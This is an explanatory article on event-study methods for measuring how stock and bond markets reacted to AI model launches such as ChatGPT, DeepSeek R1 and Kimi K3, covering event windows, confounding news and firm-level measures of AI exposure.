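# Market reactions to frontier AI launches, and how event studies separate hype from fundamentals

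## What a product launch can tell investors

An event study estimates how an event affected prices by comparing actual returns (percentage gains or losses over some period) with those expected without the event. Economists have used event studies since the 1930s, first for stock splits and later for mergers, earnings reports and changes in regulation. Since 2022 they have also studied releases of AI products and models, after which the prices of shares, crypto assets and even government bonds can move within days. They want to know how much of the price movement the launch caused, and whether the profits investors could reasonably expect would justify it.

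Interest in AI launches grew after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next ten weeks the shares of several small companies rose very quickly. On 26 January 2023 the digital media company BuzzFeed told its staff that it would use OpenAI's tools for some of its content, and its shares gained 120% that day (Bloomberg, *BuzzFeed shares surge 120% on plans to embrace OpenAI*, 2023). Five days later C3.ai, which sells AI software to large companies, announced that it would build ChatGPT into its products, and its shares rose by as much as 28% during the day (Yahoo Finance, *C3ai has soared 86% year-to-date as investor frenzy for artificial intelligence builds*, 2023). *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) points out that shares of the analytics firm BigBear.ai and the voice software maker SoundHound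 AI also climbed, although neither company had any link to ChatGPT.

None of these percentages measures the effect of ChatGPT alone. The newspaper report that revealed BuzzFeed's plans also described a deal with Meta worth almost $10 million. BigBear.ai rose by as much as 355% on 12 January, the day the US Air Force gave it a place on a contract worth up to $900 million, according to Wealth Professional's *U.S. firm's shares soar 355% after contract win*. The company still had to compete with other vendors for orders. Technology shares were also rising generally. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had its best start to a year since 2001, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 notches its best month since July* (2023). In the same month, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by more than 0.3 percentage points.

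### Price as the discounted value of cash flows

A share is a claim on the cash a company will pay out in the future. Investors discount that cash because a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar due in one year is worth about 93 cents now, and a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 21 cents. The discount rate combines the interest on a safe asset with an extra return for bearing risk.

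In the standard theory, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) sets out as background to that year's economics prize, the price of a share is the expected discounted value of its future dividends. With a constant discount rate this gives:

P = E[ D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + … ]

Here P is the price today, D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the dividends of the coming years, and r is the discount rate. E stands for the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If dividends grow at a constant rate g, the sum reduces to P = D₁/(r − g). A company that will pay $5 next year, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, is therefore worth $100 a share.

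Suppose a launch persuades investors that dividends will grow by 4% a year instead of 3%, and the share price rises from $100 to $125. The price would also reach $125 if expected growth stayed at 3% and the discount rate fell from 8% to 7%. Buyers who had only seen the company's name in the news could bid it up to $125 too. Someone who knows only that the share rose by 25% cannot tell which of these happened.

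A company's share price before a launch already reflects what investors expect from the launch. Under one of several definitions, a market is efficient if nobody can systematically beat it using public information. In such a market, the price responds at once to the unexpected part of any news and does not drift predictably afterwards. Suppose a company would be worth $110 a share with a new product and $100 without it. If investors think the launch is 80% likely, they will pay $108. The launch then adds $2, or less than 2%, even though the product is worth $10 a share. A small reaction to a launch can therefore mean that the product is unimportant or that investors already expected it.

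Researchers can measure the surprise in company earnings directly. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sorted 600 quarterly earnings announcements from 30 large US companies by comparing them with analysts' average forecasts. Earnings more than 2.5% above the forecast counted as good news, those more than 2.5% below it as bad news, and everything in between as no news, regardless of the size of the profit. Most AI launches have no such consensus forecast, so the surprise is much harder to measure.

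Efficient-market theory describes fairly well how share prices respond to many kinds of news. One study of 88 US companies that announced their first dividend found a jump of about 5% around the announcement and no significant abnormal movement before or after. The Academy concludes that the vast majority of event studies support the theory. The best-known exception is that prices tend to keep drifting in the same direction after an earnings surprise.

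### Three routes from a launch to a price

A launch can change forecasts of a company's cash flows. The stock of Nvidia, whose chips supply the computing power for AI models, rose 34% in January 2023, and Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Unleashes Stock Trader Stampede for Everything AI* (2023) noted that analysts expected the company to benefit from greater investment in AI. Companies that use AI can gain too. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* describes research by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, who argue that firms save costs and increase their free cash flow when AI speeds up their employees' work. They scored each company's exposure to generative AI by the share of tasks it could help with. Eisfeldt and Schubert report that an investor who bought the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth would have earned 44 basis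 points a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

The same technology can reduce a company's expected cash flows by helping its competitors or making its product unnecessary. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed firms in real estate, rental and leasing did worse than the less exposed ones, possibly because investors expected new entrants to displace them. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of several AI news events, found that the companies whose revenues AI threatened most directly had the sharpest share price falls around the event of 24 February 2026. Buying stocks purely for their AI label would not make threatened companies do worse.

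Gains among exposed companies are weaker evidence, since excited buyers would probably choose those companies too. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), shares with high measured sensitivity to AI beat those with low sensitivity by about 1.1% in the three days around 29 releases from leading developers, and by about 0.3% around 36 releases from other developers. The gap may be larger for leading developers because better models reveal more about future profits, but better models also get more publicity.

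A launch can also change the discount rate, and with it the value of companies that have nothing to do with AI. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. Fear of a catastrophe would have the same effect, because people have less reason to save if they do not expect to live to spend the money. Greater uncertainty about future income lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

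Share prices alone cannot reveal such a change, because they also respond to cash-flow forecasts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) therefore uses US government bonds, whose payments do not depend on any company's profits. It covers 30 major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls clustered around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

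Faster expected growth would normally raise yields. In a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi find that explaining the drop in yields would require the average release to lower expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or to lower the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as a disaster or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. They also discuss explanations that are compatible with faster growth. For example, the gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

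Falling bond yields can account for only a small part of C3.ai's 77% gain in the rally of January 2023, even if most of the company's profits lay far in the future. Lowering the discount rate by 30 basis points raises the present value of a payment due in 20 years by only about 6%. Investors may also have begun to accept a lower extra return for risk, which would have lowered the discount rate further.

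Investors can buy a stock simply because it has caught their attention, without anyone changing a forecast. The classic case is EntreMed, a biotechnology company whose shares rose 28% in November 1997, when the journal *Nature* published results on one of its experimental cancer drugs. The following May, a newspaper article brought the research to a wider public, and the shares went from $12 to $51.81 in one trading day. EntreMed's finance chief attributed the second jump to greater awareness, not new findings, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

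On 6 February 2023, during the early AI rally, SoundHound rose 40%, BigBear.ai nearly 21% and C3.ai 11%, while users of Stocktwits, a social media site for investors, were sharing their names. One trader quoted in *AI stocks rally in latest Wall Street craze sparked by ChatGPT* (Singh and Biswas, 2023) called AI "just the hot buzzword of the month". Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, could also have pushed the shares up by rushing to close their positions, but an analyst at the data firm S3 Partners saw no significant amount of this. Saggu and Ante found large gains in AI-themed crypto assets too, and suggest that small investors may treat heavy media coverage as a sign of quality.

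A share price that stays up after an announcement doesn't prove that investors learned something about profits, because attention can have a lasting effect. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that companies that announced a change to a dotcom name during the internet boom gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and the study found no later decline.

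BuzzFeed shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart using a single price move. Its 120% gain brought its market value to nearly $300 million, so the day's trading added roughly $160 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that is the value of an extra $16 million in cash every year, forever. The Meta deal, at less than $10 million in total, could justify only a fraction of that increase. Analysts at the investment bank Cowen thought AI could lower the cost of content but called the timing and impact unclear. An investor expecting very large savings and one following the crowd would both have bought the shares that day.

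### Hype and fundamentals

The fundamentals of an asset are its future cash flows and the rate at which investors discount them. Hype is the part of a price move that investors could not justify with reasonable forecasts of fundamentals based on the information available at the time. Attention is an obvious source of hype, but careless cash-flow forecasts can also produce it.

A forecast can prove wrong without having been hype. If a company has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, $100 million is a reasonable price on the information available. A buyer at that price will still lose everything nine times out of ten. If another buyer pays $400 million and the company succeeds, $300 million of that price was hype, even though the buyer made a profit.

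The theory allows for errors of any size, provided that nobody could have predicted them from what was known at the time. If prices are good forecasts of discounted dividends, they should therefore vary less than the discounted dividends that companies go on to pay. The economist Robert Shiller tested this in 1981 and found that US share prices had varied far more. Critics objected to the statistics, and later tests that met their objection also rejected the theory. These tests are strong evidence against the combination of a constant discount rate and rational forecasts. However, the discount rate may vary, and the tests cannot show that the reaction to any particular launch was excessive.

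### The steps of an event study

An event study begins by isolating the movement that needs explaining. Its basic quantity is the abnormal return, the actual return minus the return expected without the event. If BuzzFeed would have risen by 2% on an ordinary day with the same market conditions, its abnormal return on 26 January 2023 was 118%. Nobody can observe that 2%, however. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, describe it as an unobserved counterfactual, which the researcher has to estimate. The work usually proceeds as follows:

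1. Date the launch and choose the event window, the days over which to measure its effect. This guards against missing an early leak or a slow response. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, for example, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).
2. Choose the assets by a rule that does not depend on how they performed. BuzzFeed and C3.ai became well-known examples because they rose. The Chinese search company Baidu was also planning a chatbot, and the news failed to lift its shares. A sample of famous winners would leave it out.
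3. Estimate the expected return, usually from the asset's behaviour on earlier days. Without this step a researcher would credit the launch with the general rise in technology shares.
4. Calculate the abnormal returns, add them up over the event window, and average them across assets. Adding them up captures a reaction that takes several days. Averaging reduces the influence of news about one company, such as BigBear.ai's Air Force contract.
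5. Test whether the result is larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce. Small, volatile companies often have large daily moves for no apparent reason.
6. Follow the prices after the event window and compare them with later profits and revised forecasts. This guards against treating a brief surge as a lasting change in value, though later results have to be judged against what investors could have known at the time.

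The third step has a problem that Eugene Fama, one of the method's founders, pointed out in 1970. Any test of whether prices respond correctly to news also tests the researcher's model of expected returns, so an odd result may mean that either the market or the model was wrong. The problem is usually small over a day or two, because expected returns over such a short period are close to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu find that the standard methods remain reliable over short periods when the timing of events is effectively random, but that errors in the model can cause serious bias over long periods or in volatile markets.

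AI launches raise another problem because every company shares the same event date. In a study of stock splits or first dividends, each company has its own date, so unrelated news tends to average out. On the day of ChatGPT's release, any other news that moved technology shares affected many of them together, and adding more companies to the sample does not remove its effect.

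## Choosing the launch date and the event window

When all the companies in a sample share one event date, a mistake in that date distorts every abnormal return in the study. Investors may learn what matters about a model before or after its release day, which is the obvious choice of event date. DeepSeek released R1 on Monday, 20 January 2025, when US exchanges were closed for a public holiday. Nvidia's shares did not crash until the following Monday, when they fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) note in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*. A study that measured only the first two trading days after the release would have missed the crash.

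### Finding the day investors learned the news

A quarterly earnings report gives investors most of its news at one known moment, but news about an AI model comes out over days or weeks. It includes the developer's benchmark scores, the price, independent test results, and usage figures. Each can have its own date, so the researcher first has to decide which to study.

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) found that machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately, but the wider public reaction peaked a week later. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy points out that the first usage figures and outside analyses had also circulated before prices moved.

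DeepSeek had published the best-known cost estimate even earlier, on 27 December 2024, in a technical report on R1's base model. The estimate was about $5.6 million for the training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. It had been public for a month when chip stocks fell on 27 January. The date of the price move fits two explanations. Investors may have believed the figure only after outsiders had tried R1, in which case 27 January is a reasonable date for the news that the claim was credible. Or most of them may not have heard of it until then, as with EntreMed's drug results.

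Investors reacted much faster to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on Thursday, 16 July 2026. Taboga treats their reaction as almost immediate. The benchmark scores alone were a surprise. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months. Investors had also lived through the R1 crash, which may have made them quicker to sell.

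### Leaks, early access and staged releases

Leakage occurs when prices respond to news before its official announcement. Suppose again that a company is worth $110 a share with a new product and $100 without it. If investors think a launch is 20% likely, they will pay $102. A leak then raises the probability to 90% and the price to $109, and the launch adds the last dollar. The measured gain is 0.9% if the event window opens on launch day and 7.8% if it opens before the leak.

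Analysts usually check for leaks by looking at abnormal returns in the days before the launch. A steady rise suggests a leak, though unrelated good news could also cause it.

Developers sometimes reveal a model long before they sell it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced coding and security skills, and said it was too powerful for public release. Shares in Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit fell 6% to 8% on 9 April, according to Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026). Only selected governments and companies could use Mythos for roughly two months, according to Barchart. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. Investors already knew much about what the model could do, so the price reaction that day would have reflected only new information, such as how widely Anthropic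 would sell it and with what restrictions.

Kimi K3 came out in two stages. Customers could use it from 16 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights, the numerical parameters others need to run the model themselves, on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The later date is a poor choice for studying how investors value open weights, because Moonshot had announced it in advance and only a surprise, such as a delay or a restrictive licence, would have been news.

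On 17 July, after K3's launch, Bloomberg reported that the model had designed a working chip in 48 hours using open-source tools. Shares in Cadence Design, which sells chip-design software, fell 9.5% that day, and those of its competitor Synopsys fell almost 8%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. For these two companies, 17 July is probably a better event date than the launch date.

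### Trading hours, time zones and holidays

The researcher also has to match the news to the first session in which investors could trade on it. US exchanges close at 4 pm in New York, so an announcement at 5 pm cannot affect that day's closing price. Reports of the same launch can fall on both sides of the close. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) appeared just after 7 pm New York time on 9 November 2026, which would make 10 November the first trading day for Claude Fable 5.2. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) went up at 3:20 pm, while the market was still open. The researcher should use the earliest public report and convert its time to the exchange's time zone. MacKinlay advises including both the announcement day and the day after, partly to catch news that comes out after the close.

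Markets in other time zones complicate the dating further. The chipmaker TSMC rose 1.2% in Taiwan on 16 July and fell 7.3% the next day. Taiwan's exchange closes hours before New York's opens, so the fall could be a response to K3, to the previous night's sell-off of chip shares in the United States, or to both. Choe (2026) notes in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* that South Korea's market was closed for a holiday on 17 July. Shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix therefore could not react in Seoul until Monday, 20 July. Counting trading days separately for each exchange avoids treating a holiday as a day when prices did not move.

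### How long the window should be

A short window keeps out unrelated news but misses leaks and slow reactions. A longer window catches them but also includes more unrelated news and ordinary price fluctuations. If a share's daily returns are independent of one another and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 3%, the standard deviation over ten days is 3% × √10, or about 9.5%. A 6% fall caused by a launch would therefore stand out in a one-day window but be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a ten-day one.

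Extending the Kimi K3 window by two trading days would have included a partial recovery. Nvidia edged up 0.2% on 20 July, Newsday reported, and AI stocks rose again the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI stocks lead Wall Street higher* (2026). By then the oil price had passed $91 a barrel. Moonshot had also paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within days Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. A researcher could reasonably count the pause's effect on prices as part of the launch's effect, because the launch caused the pause, but Opus 5 was a separate event, even if Anthropic hurried it out in response.

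Launches are now so frequent that even a one-week window may contain two. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week as the Claude Cowork plug-ins that triggered a sell-off in software shares. Such overlaps also complicate the statistical tests in a sample of many releases.

### Returns after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga measures each reaction from the closing price on the first day of the window to the closing price on the last. This covers one US trading day for R1 (Monday 27 January) and two for K3 (16 and 17 July).

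| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Closing prices compared | 24 and 27 January | 15 and 17 July |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
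| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses. In January 2025, they were the suppliers of computing power. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces), while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview. If developers could build and run strong models so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than analysts had forecast. Demand for chips kept growing, but investors could not know that at the time.

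Nothing about K3 suggested a similar drop in costs. At $15 per million output tokens, it was half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times the price of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It also used more tokens than most models, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga concludes that investors learned of one more credible supplier at existing prices. That would hurt companies that sell models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Goldman Sachs linked the falls in Zhipu and MiniMax to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could keep its lead, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large other businesses, fell very little.

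There are other possible reasons for that. Both companies have invested in Moonshot, as Gordon notes, so they stood to gain from its success. Newsday (2026) reported that Alibaba's shares also rose on 16 July because a Chinese regulator had approved Apple's AI tool, which will include Alibaba's Qwen model. Zhipu's share price was already very high and unstable. According to Fortune (2026), its shares had risen by more than 1,100% by mid-July, at times valuing the company at over $127 billion on annual revenue of $106 million. Fortune reported that they fell 40% in two days after K3, while Taboga's figure is 35.1%, presumably because Fortune counted a different two days.

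Taboga calls these figures descriptive and does not claim that the launches caused them. They are raw returns, not abnormal returns, and where each window starts and ends is partly a matter of judgement. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also included a broader sell-off of chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news can push prices up as well as down, so the launches may have lowered prices by less or more than the observed falls.

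The measured reaction to K3 depends heavily on when the window opens. The semiconductor index fell 1.6% on 17 July, which means it had already fallen about 4.3% on 16 July. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributed the losses on 16 July to long-standing worries that chip shares had risen too far and that demand might not last, and did not mention K3. A window that opened at the close on 16 July would show the index down 1.6% and Nvidia down about 2.3%, half of Taboga's figure. Some traders may well have sold on 16 July because of K3, so the shorter window could leave out part of the reaction. Minute-by-minute prices would help, but they might not settle the question because chip shares were already falling.

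### Listing confounding news

Researchers can find confounding news by reading a news agency's market report for each day of the window and noting what else happened, when, and which assets it should have moved in which direction. On 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech at the Brookings Institution that the central bank might slow its interest rate rises as soon as December. The S&P 500 rose 3.1% and the Nasdaq Composite 4.4%. Comparing technology shares with the rest of the market would remove only part of the speech's effect, because lower interest rates most benefit companies whose profits lie far in the future.

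The time of day matters as much as the date for Claude Fable 5. On 9 June 2026 the S&P 500 was up 1% early on, then fell as much as 2.3%. By about 1 pm it had already hit that low and recovered to 1.7% down, according to Choe's *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week* (2026). Bloomberg published *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) at 1 pm. The index closed only 0.3% down, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More swings for AI stocks drag Wall Street back* (2026), so it gained about 1.4% in the three hours after the news. Unless the launch had leaked, it cannot explain the morning's fall. Some software shares did fall in the afternoon, and Barchart blamed the new models.

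That day's list would also include President Trump's statement that Iran was responsible for downing an American military helicopter and that the United States "must" respond. WDEF's *Another sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* reports that oil prices had been falling but recovered some of their losses after Trump spoke. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which could affect how investors valued other AI companies.

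The market was even more unsettled in November 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5% after Democratic victories in the midterm elections raised fears of tighter AI regulation, according to Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026). Four days later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the S&P 500 rose 2.3%. The Associated Press' *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026) attributed the rally to a 5.8% drop in the oil price and strong company profits, and did not mention the model. Nvidia fell 4.3% because it was investigating its chief executive's relationship with a business executive who, according to *The New York Times*, US intelligence believed was gathering information for China.

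The results for two other companies also depend on the window. The chipmaker AMD gained 13.3% on 9 November after losing 11% the week before, so it was up only about 1% from the end of October. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, gained 5.6% on 9 November but was still down about 11% from the end of October. Neither window isolates the effect of Fable 5.2, because the shorter one includes the rebound and the longer one also includes the election.

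OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, so a month-long window around either model's release would also include the other's. By 17 November, AI shares had been through another sell-off and the US market was falling again, though more gently, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks hold steadier following their latest sell-off* (2026).

If confounding news affects only one company, the researcher can leave that company out, as with Nvidia on 9 November. If the news has a precise time, prices from a few hours on either side of the launch may separate the effect of the news from that of the launch. News that moves a whole sector at the same moment as the launch is much harder to remove, and sometimes it is best to drop the launch from the sample.

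### Fixing the window before seeing the returns

Choosing the window after looking at prices makes chance movements look like effects. There were five US trading days from the release of R1 to 27 January. If a researcher calls a day unusual when chance alone would produce such a move once in 20 days, picking the most striking of five independent days raises the probability of a false alarm from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Nvidia's 17% fall is far too large to dismiss as chance, but most launches have smaller effects. Taboga took the windows from market commentary, which concentrates on days when prices moved, so the same problem applies.

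The following rules reduce it:

1. Write down which piece of news the study is about, such as a model's abilities, its price or the publication of its weights.
2. Date that news from announcements and press reports, never from prices. Start with the first session on each exchange in which investors could have traded on it.
3. If a delayed reaction seems likely, choose a trigger in advance that does not depend on share prices. "The first trading day after the app tops the US download chart" would have given a date close to the R1 crash without anyone looking at Nvidia.
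4. Set one main window, for example the first trading day and the next, and one longer window for leaks and slow reactions. Report both, even if one shows nothing.
5. Draw up the list of confounding news, and decide which companies or launches to exclude, before calculating any returns.
6. Save a dated copy of these choices. For a famous launch whose outcome everyone knows, ask someone who has not seen the returns to date the news, or use the rules already written for a different set of launches.

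## Choosing the assets and measuring their exposure to AI

After fixing the event window, the researcher has to decide which assets' returns to measure. The simplest choice is an index such as the Nasdaq 100, but its return combines the effect of the launch with that of the day's other news, and one company's gain can hide another's loss. Several studies of AI launches therefore use a stated measure to rank companies by exposure, meaning how strongly their value should depend on AI progress, and then compare the returns of more and less exposed companies.

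Suppose a launch adds 3% to the value of highly exposed companies and 1% to that of slightly exposed ones, and a drop in interest rates on the same day adds 2% to every share. The two groups rise by 5% and 3%. An index split equally between them rises by 4%, half of it because of interest rates, but the gap of 2 percentage points between the groups is due entirely to the launch.

That gap is the difference between the launch's effects on the two groups, which is less than its full effect on the exposed companies. Other news cancels out only if it moves both groups equally. If the drop in rates added 3% to the highly exposed companies, the gap would be 3% and a third of it would come from interest rates. Studies of ChatGPT's release run this risk because Jerome Powell gave a speech the same day.

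Researchers have to measure exposure with data from before the launch, or the sample may consist of stocks already known to have risen. After a launch, people tend to call any stock that has risen an AI stock, and companies change how they describe themselves. In August 2023, for example, Goldman Sachs published a list of "near-term beneficiaries of AI" that favoured companies whose shares had recently done well.

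Researchers have used four kinds of measure:

| Measure | Typical data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks | Job descriptions and staff numbers | Shows where AI could be useful, but not whether the company will profit |
| Products sold | Annual reports, analysts' lists of suppliers | Misses companies that only use AI |
| Labels and names | Company names, words used in earnings calls, categories on crypto listing sites | Companies can choose words that attract investors |
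| Past co-movement | Share prices and figures on AI use | Noisy, and gives no reason for the link |

### Scoring companies by their workers' tasks

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, built the first measure of how exposed the workforces of listed US companies are to generative AI. They have since revised the study with Bledi Taska. The fuller version, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), follows company profits up to the third quarter of 2024. It calculates exposure in three steps:

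1. **Tasks.** O*NET, a database of the US Department of Labor, divides 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model gave each task a score, using a rubric that the researchers supplied. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require additional software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise. Writing code for a web application scores 1, researching the facts and law of a court case 0.5, and connecting an air conditioner 0. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5.
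2. **Occupations.** An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Telemarketers come out at 0.96, computer programmers at 0.85 and stonemasons at 0.
3. **Companies.** A company's exposure is the average for its occupations, weighted by the share of its staff in each. The data firm Revelio Labs estimates these shares from LinkedIn and other online career profiles.

In symbols, the exposure of company f is:

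X_f = Σ s_fo × X_o

Here X_o is the exposure of occupation o, s_fo is the share of company f's staff in that occupation, and Σ means adding up over all occupations. A company with 40% programmers and 60% stonemasons would score 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.34, close to the average of 0.35 for the 2,518 companies in the sample.

The staff data date from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The task scores date from 2023, so they contain some hindsight about what the technology could do. They contain no hindsight about share prices, because the model was given only a task and an occupation, without a company's name. Research assistants also scored some of the tasks, and their scores largely matched the model's. Scores from repeated runs of the model agreed with one another more closely than the assistants' scores did.

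In slides also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025) rank the largest US companies by their exposure to generative AI. IBM scores highest at 0.488 and Starbucks lowest at 0.119. Four-fifths of all companies in the sample score between 0.27 and 0.44, because nearly every large company employs some programmers, accountants and office staff.

A high exposure score means that AI could change much of a company's work, for better or worse. Intuit and ServiceNow are among the 15 most exposed large companies, and shares in both fell when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. AI may make their programmers faster and still threaten their products, but the task measure covers only the work inside the company.

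### The return gap after ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and colleagues measured the reaction to ChatGPT with a long-short portfolio, whose return is the difference between the returns of the most and least exposed fifths of companies. Larger companies have more weight in both groups. The weighted average exposure was about 0.45 in the top fifth and 0.26 in the bottom fifth.

From 30 November to 14 December 2022, the portfolio earned 0.45% a day, or 0.44% after adjusting for movements in the whole market. Over 11 trading days, that comes to almost 5%. The portfolio had shown no clear trend in the three months before the release, and the gap did not close in the three months after it. In the first version of the study, from May 2023, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang reported a total gain of more than 9% up to 31 March 2023. That figure includes a second jump in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4,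 which investors already knew was coming.

An industry index would have hidden much of this. Finance shares as a group did badly in the two weeks after the release, but the more exposed finance companies did much better than the less exposed ones. Industry accounts for only 31% of the variation in companies' exposure.

Technology companies could still have produced the result, either because they sell AI or because they gained most from the prospect of lower interest rates. Eisfeldt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the information and professional services sectors. They also removed the part of each return that tends to go with five common factors: the market and a company's size, valuation, profitability and investment. With that adjustment, the gap was 0.38% a day without the two sectors and 0.35% with them. Comparing companies only with others in their own industry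 gave a gap of 0.30% or 0.23% a day, depending on how the researchers defined an industry. These comparisons used thirds of the companies instead of fifths, so the gap should be smaller.

The tests make it unlikely that technology shares alone explain the gap, but they do not fully remove the effect of Powell's speech, because two companies in the same industry can differ in how far in the future their profits are. A window opening on 1 December would show how much of the gap arose after the day of the speech.

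Eisfeldt and colleagues also set the task measure against four measures of product exposure:

- whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, after reading the description of the business in a company's annual report, judged that its products enable or use generative AI
- how often AI terms appear in the same description
- whether the company is on the Goldman Sachs list
- what share of its employees have AI skills on their résumés.

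Three of the four product measures were associated with higher returns when the researchers tested them one at a time. A company whose workers' task exposure was 0.078 higher (one standard deviation) gained 1.7 percentage points more over the event window, and still 1.4 points more after controlling for industry and all four product measures. Because the Goldman Sachs list was made with hindsight, controlling for it probably attributes too much of the price rises to products. A task effect that remains after this control is therefore more convincing.

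### Data that competitors cannot easily copy

If every company can buy the same chatbot, competition should eventually force them to pass the savings on to customers. Shareholders can expect to keep the savings only if something stops competitors from matching them. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that a company's own data often provides this protection. A bank with years of recorded customer questions can adapt a chatbot to its business in a way that a new competitor cannot.

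The researchers measured these data assets in two ways. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to score companies' annual reports from 0 to 3 for evidence of data that would be useful to generative AI. They also estimated the share of each company's staff in jobs that involve managing data, assuming that companies with many data managers have valuable data. By both measures, exposure raised returns significantly more in companies with greater data assets. For a company with a data score of 0, the estimated effect of exposure was close to zero.

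Enthusiasm for AI alone would not obviously produce this pattern, especially since the comparison is within industries. But it might if investors bought data-rich companies because they saw them as more modern. Evidence on what companies later did with the technology can help distinguish these explanations.

### Later evidence from jobs and profits

The expected savings could come from replacing workers or making them more productive. To separate the two, Eisfeldt and colleagues used O*NET's distinction between core tasks, which are central to an occupation, and supplemental tasks, which are less important. Correcting errors is a core task for proofreaders, so a model that does it cheaply may replace them. Preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for architects, who could use the time saved to win and design more projects.

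Between ChatGPT's release and August 2023, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had 8% fewer job postings than otherwise expected, and their wages up to October were 0.6% lower. The effects were 66% larger for postings and 97% larger for wages if all of an occupation's exposure came from core tasks. A slump in technology hiring for other reasons could have looked similar, so the researchers also compared occupations within the same company and found the same pattern.

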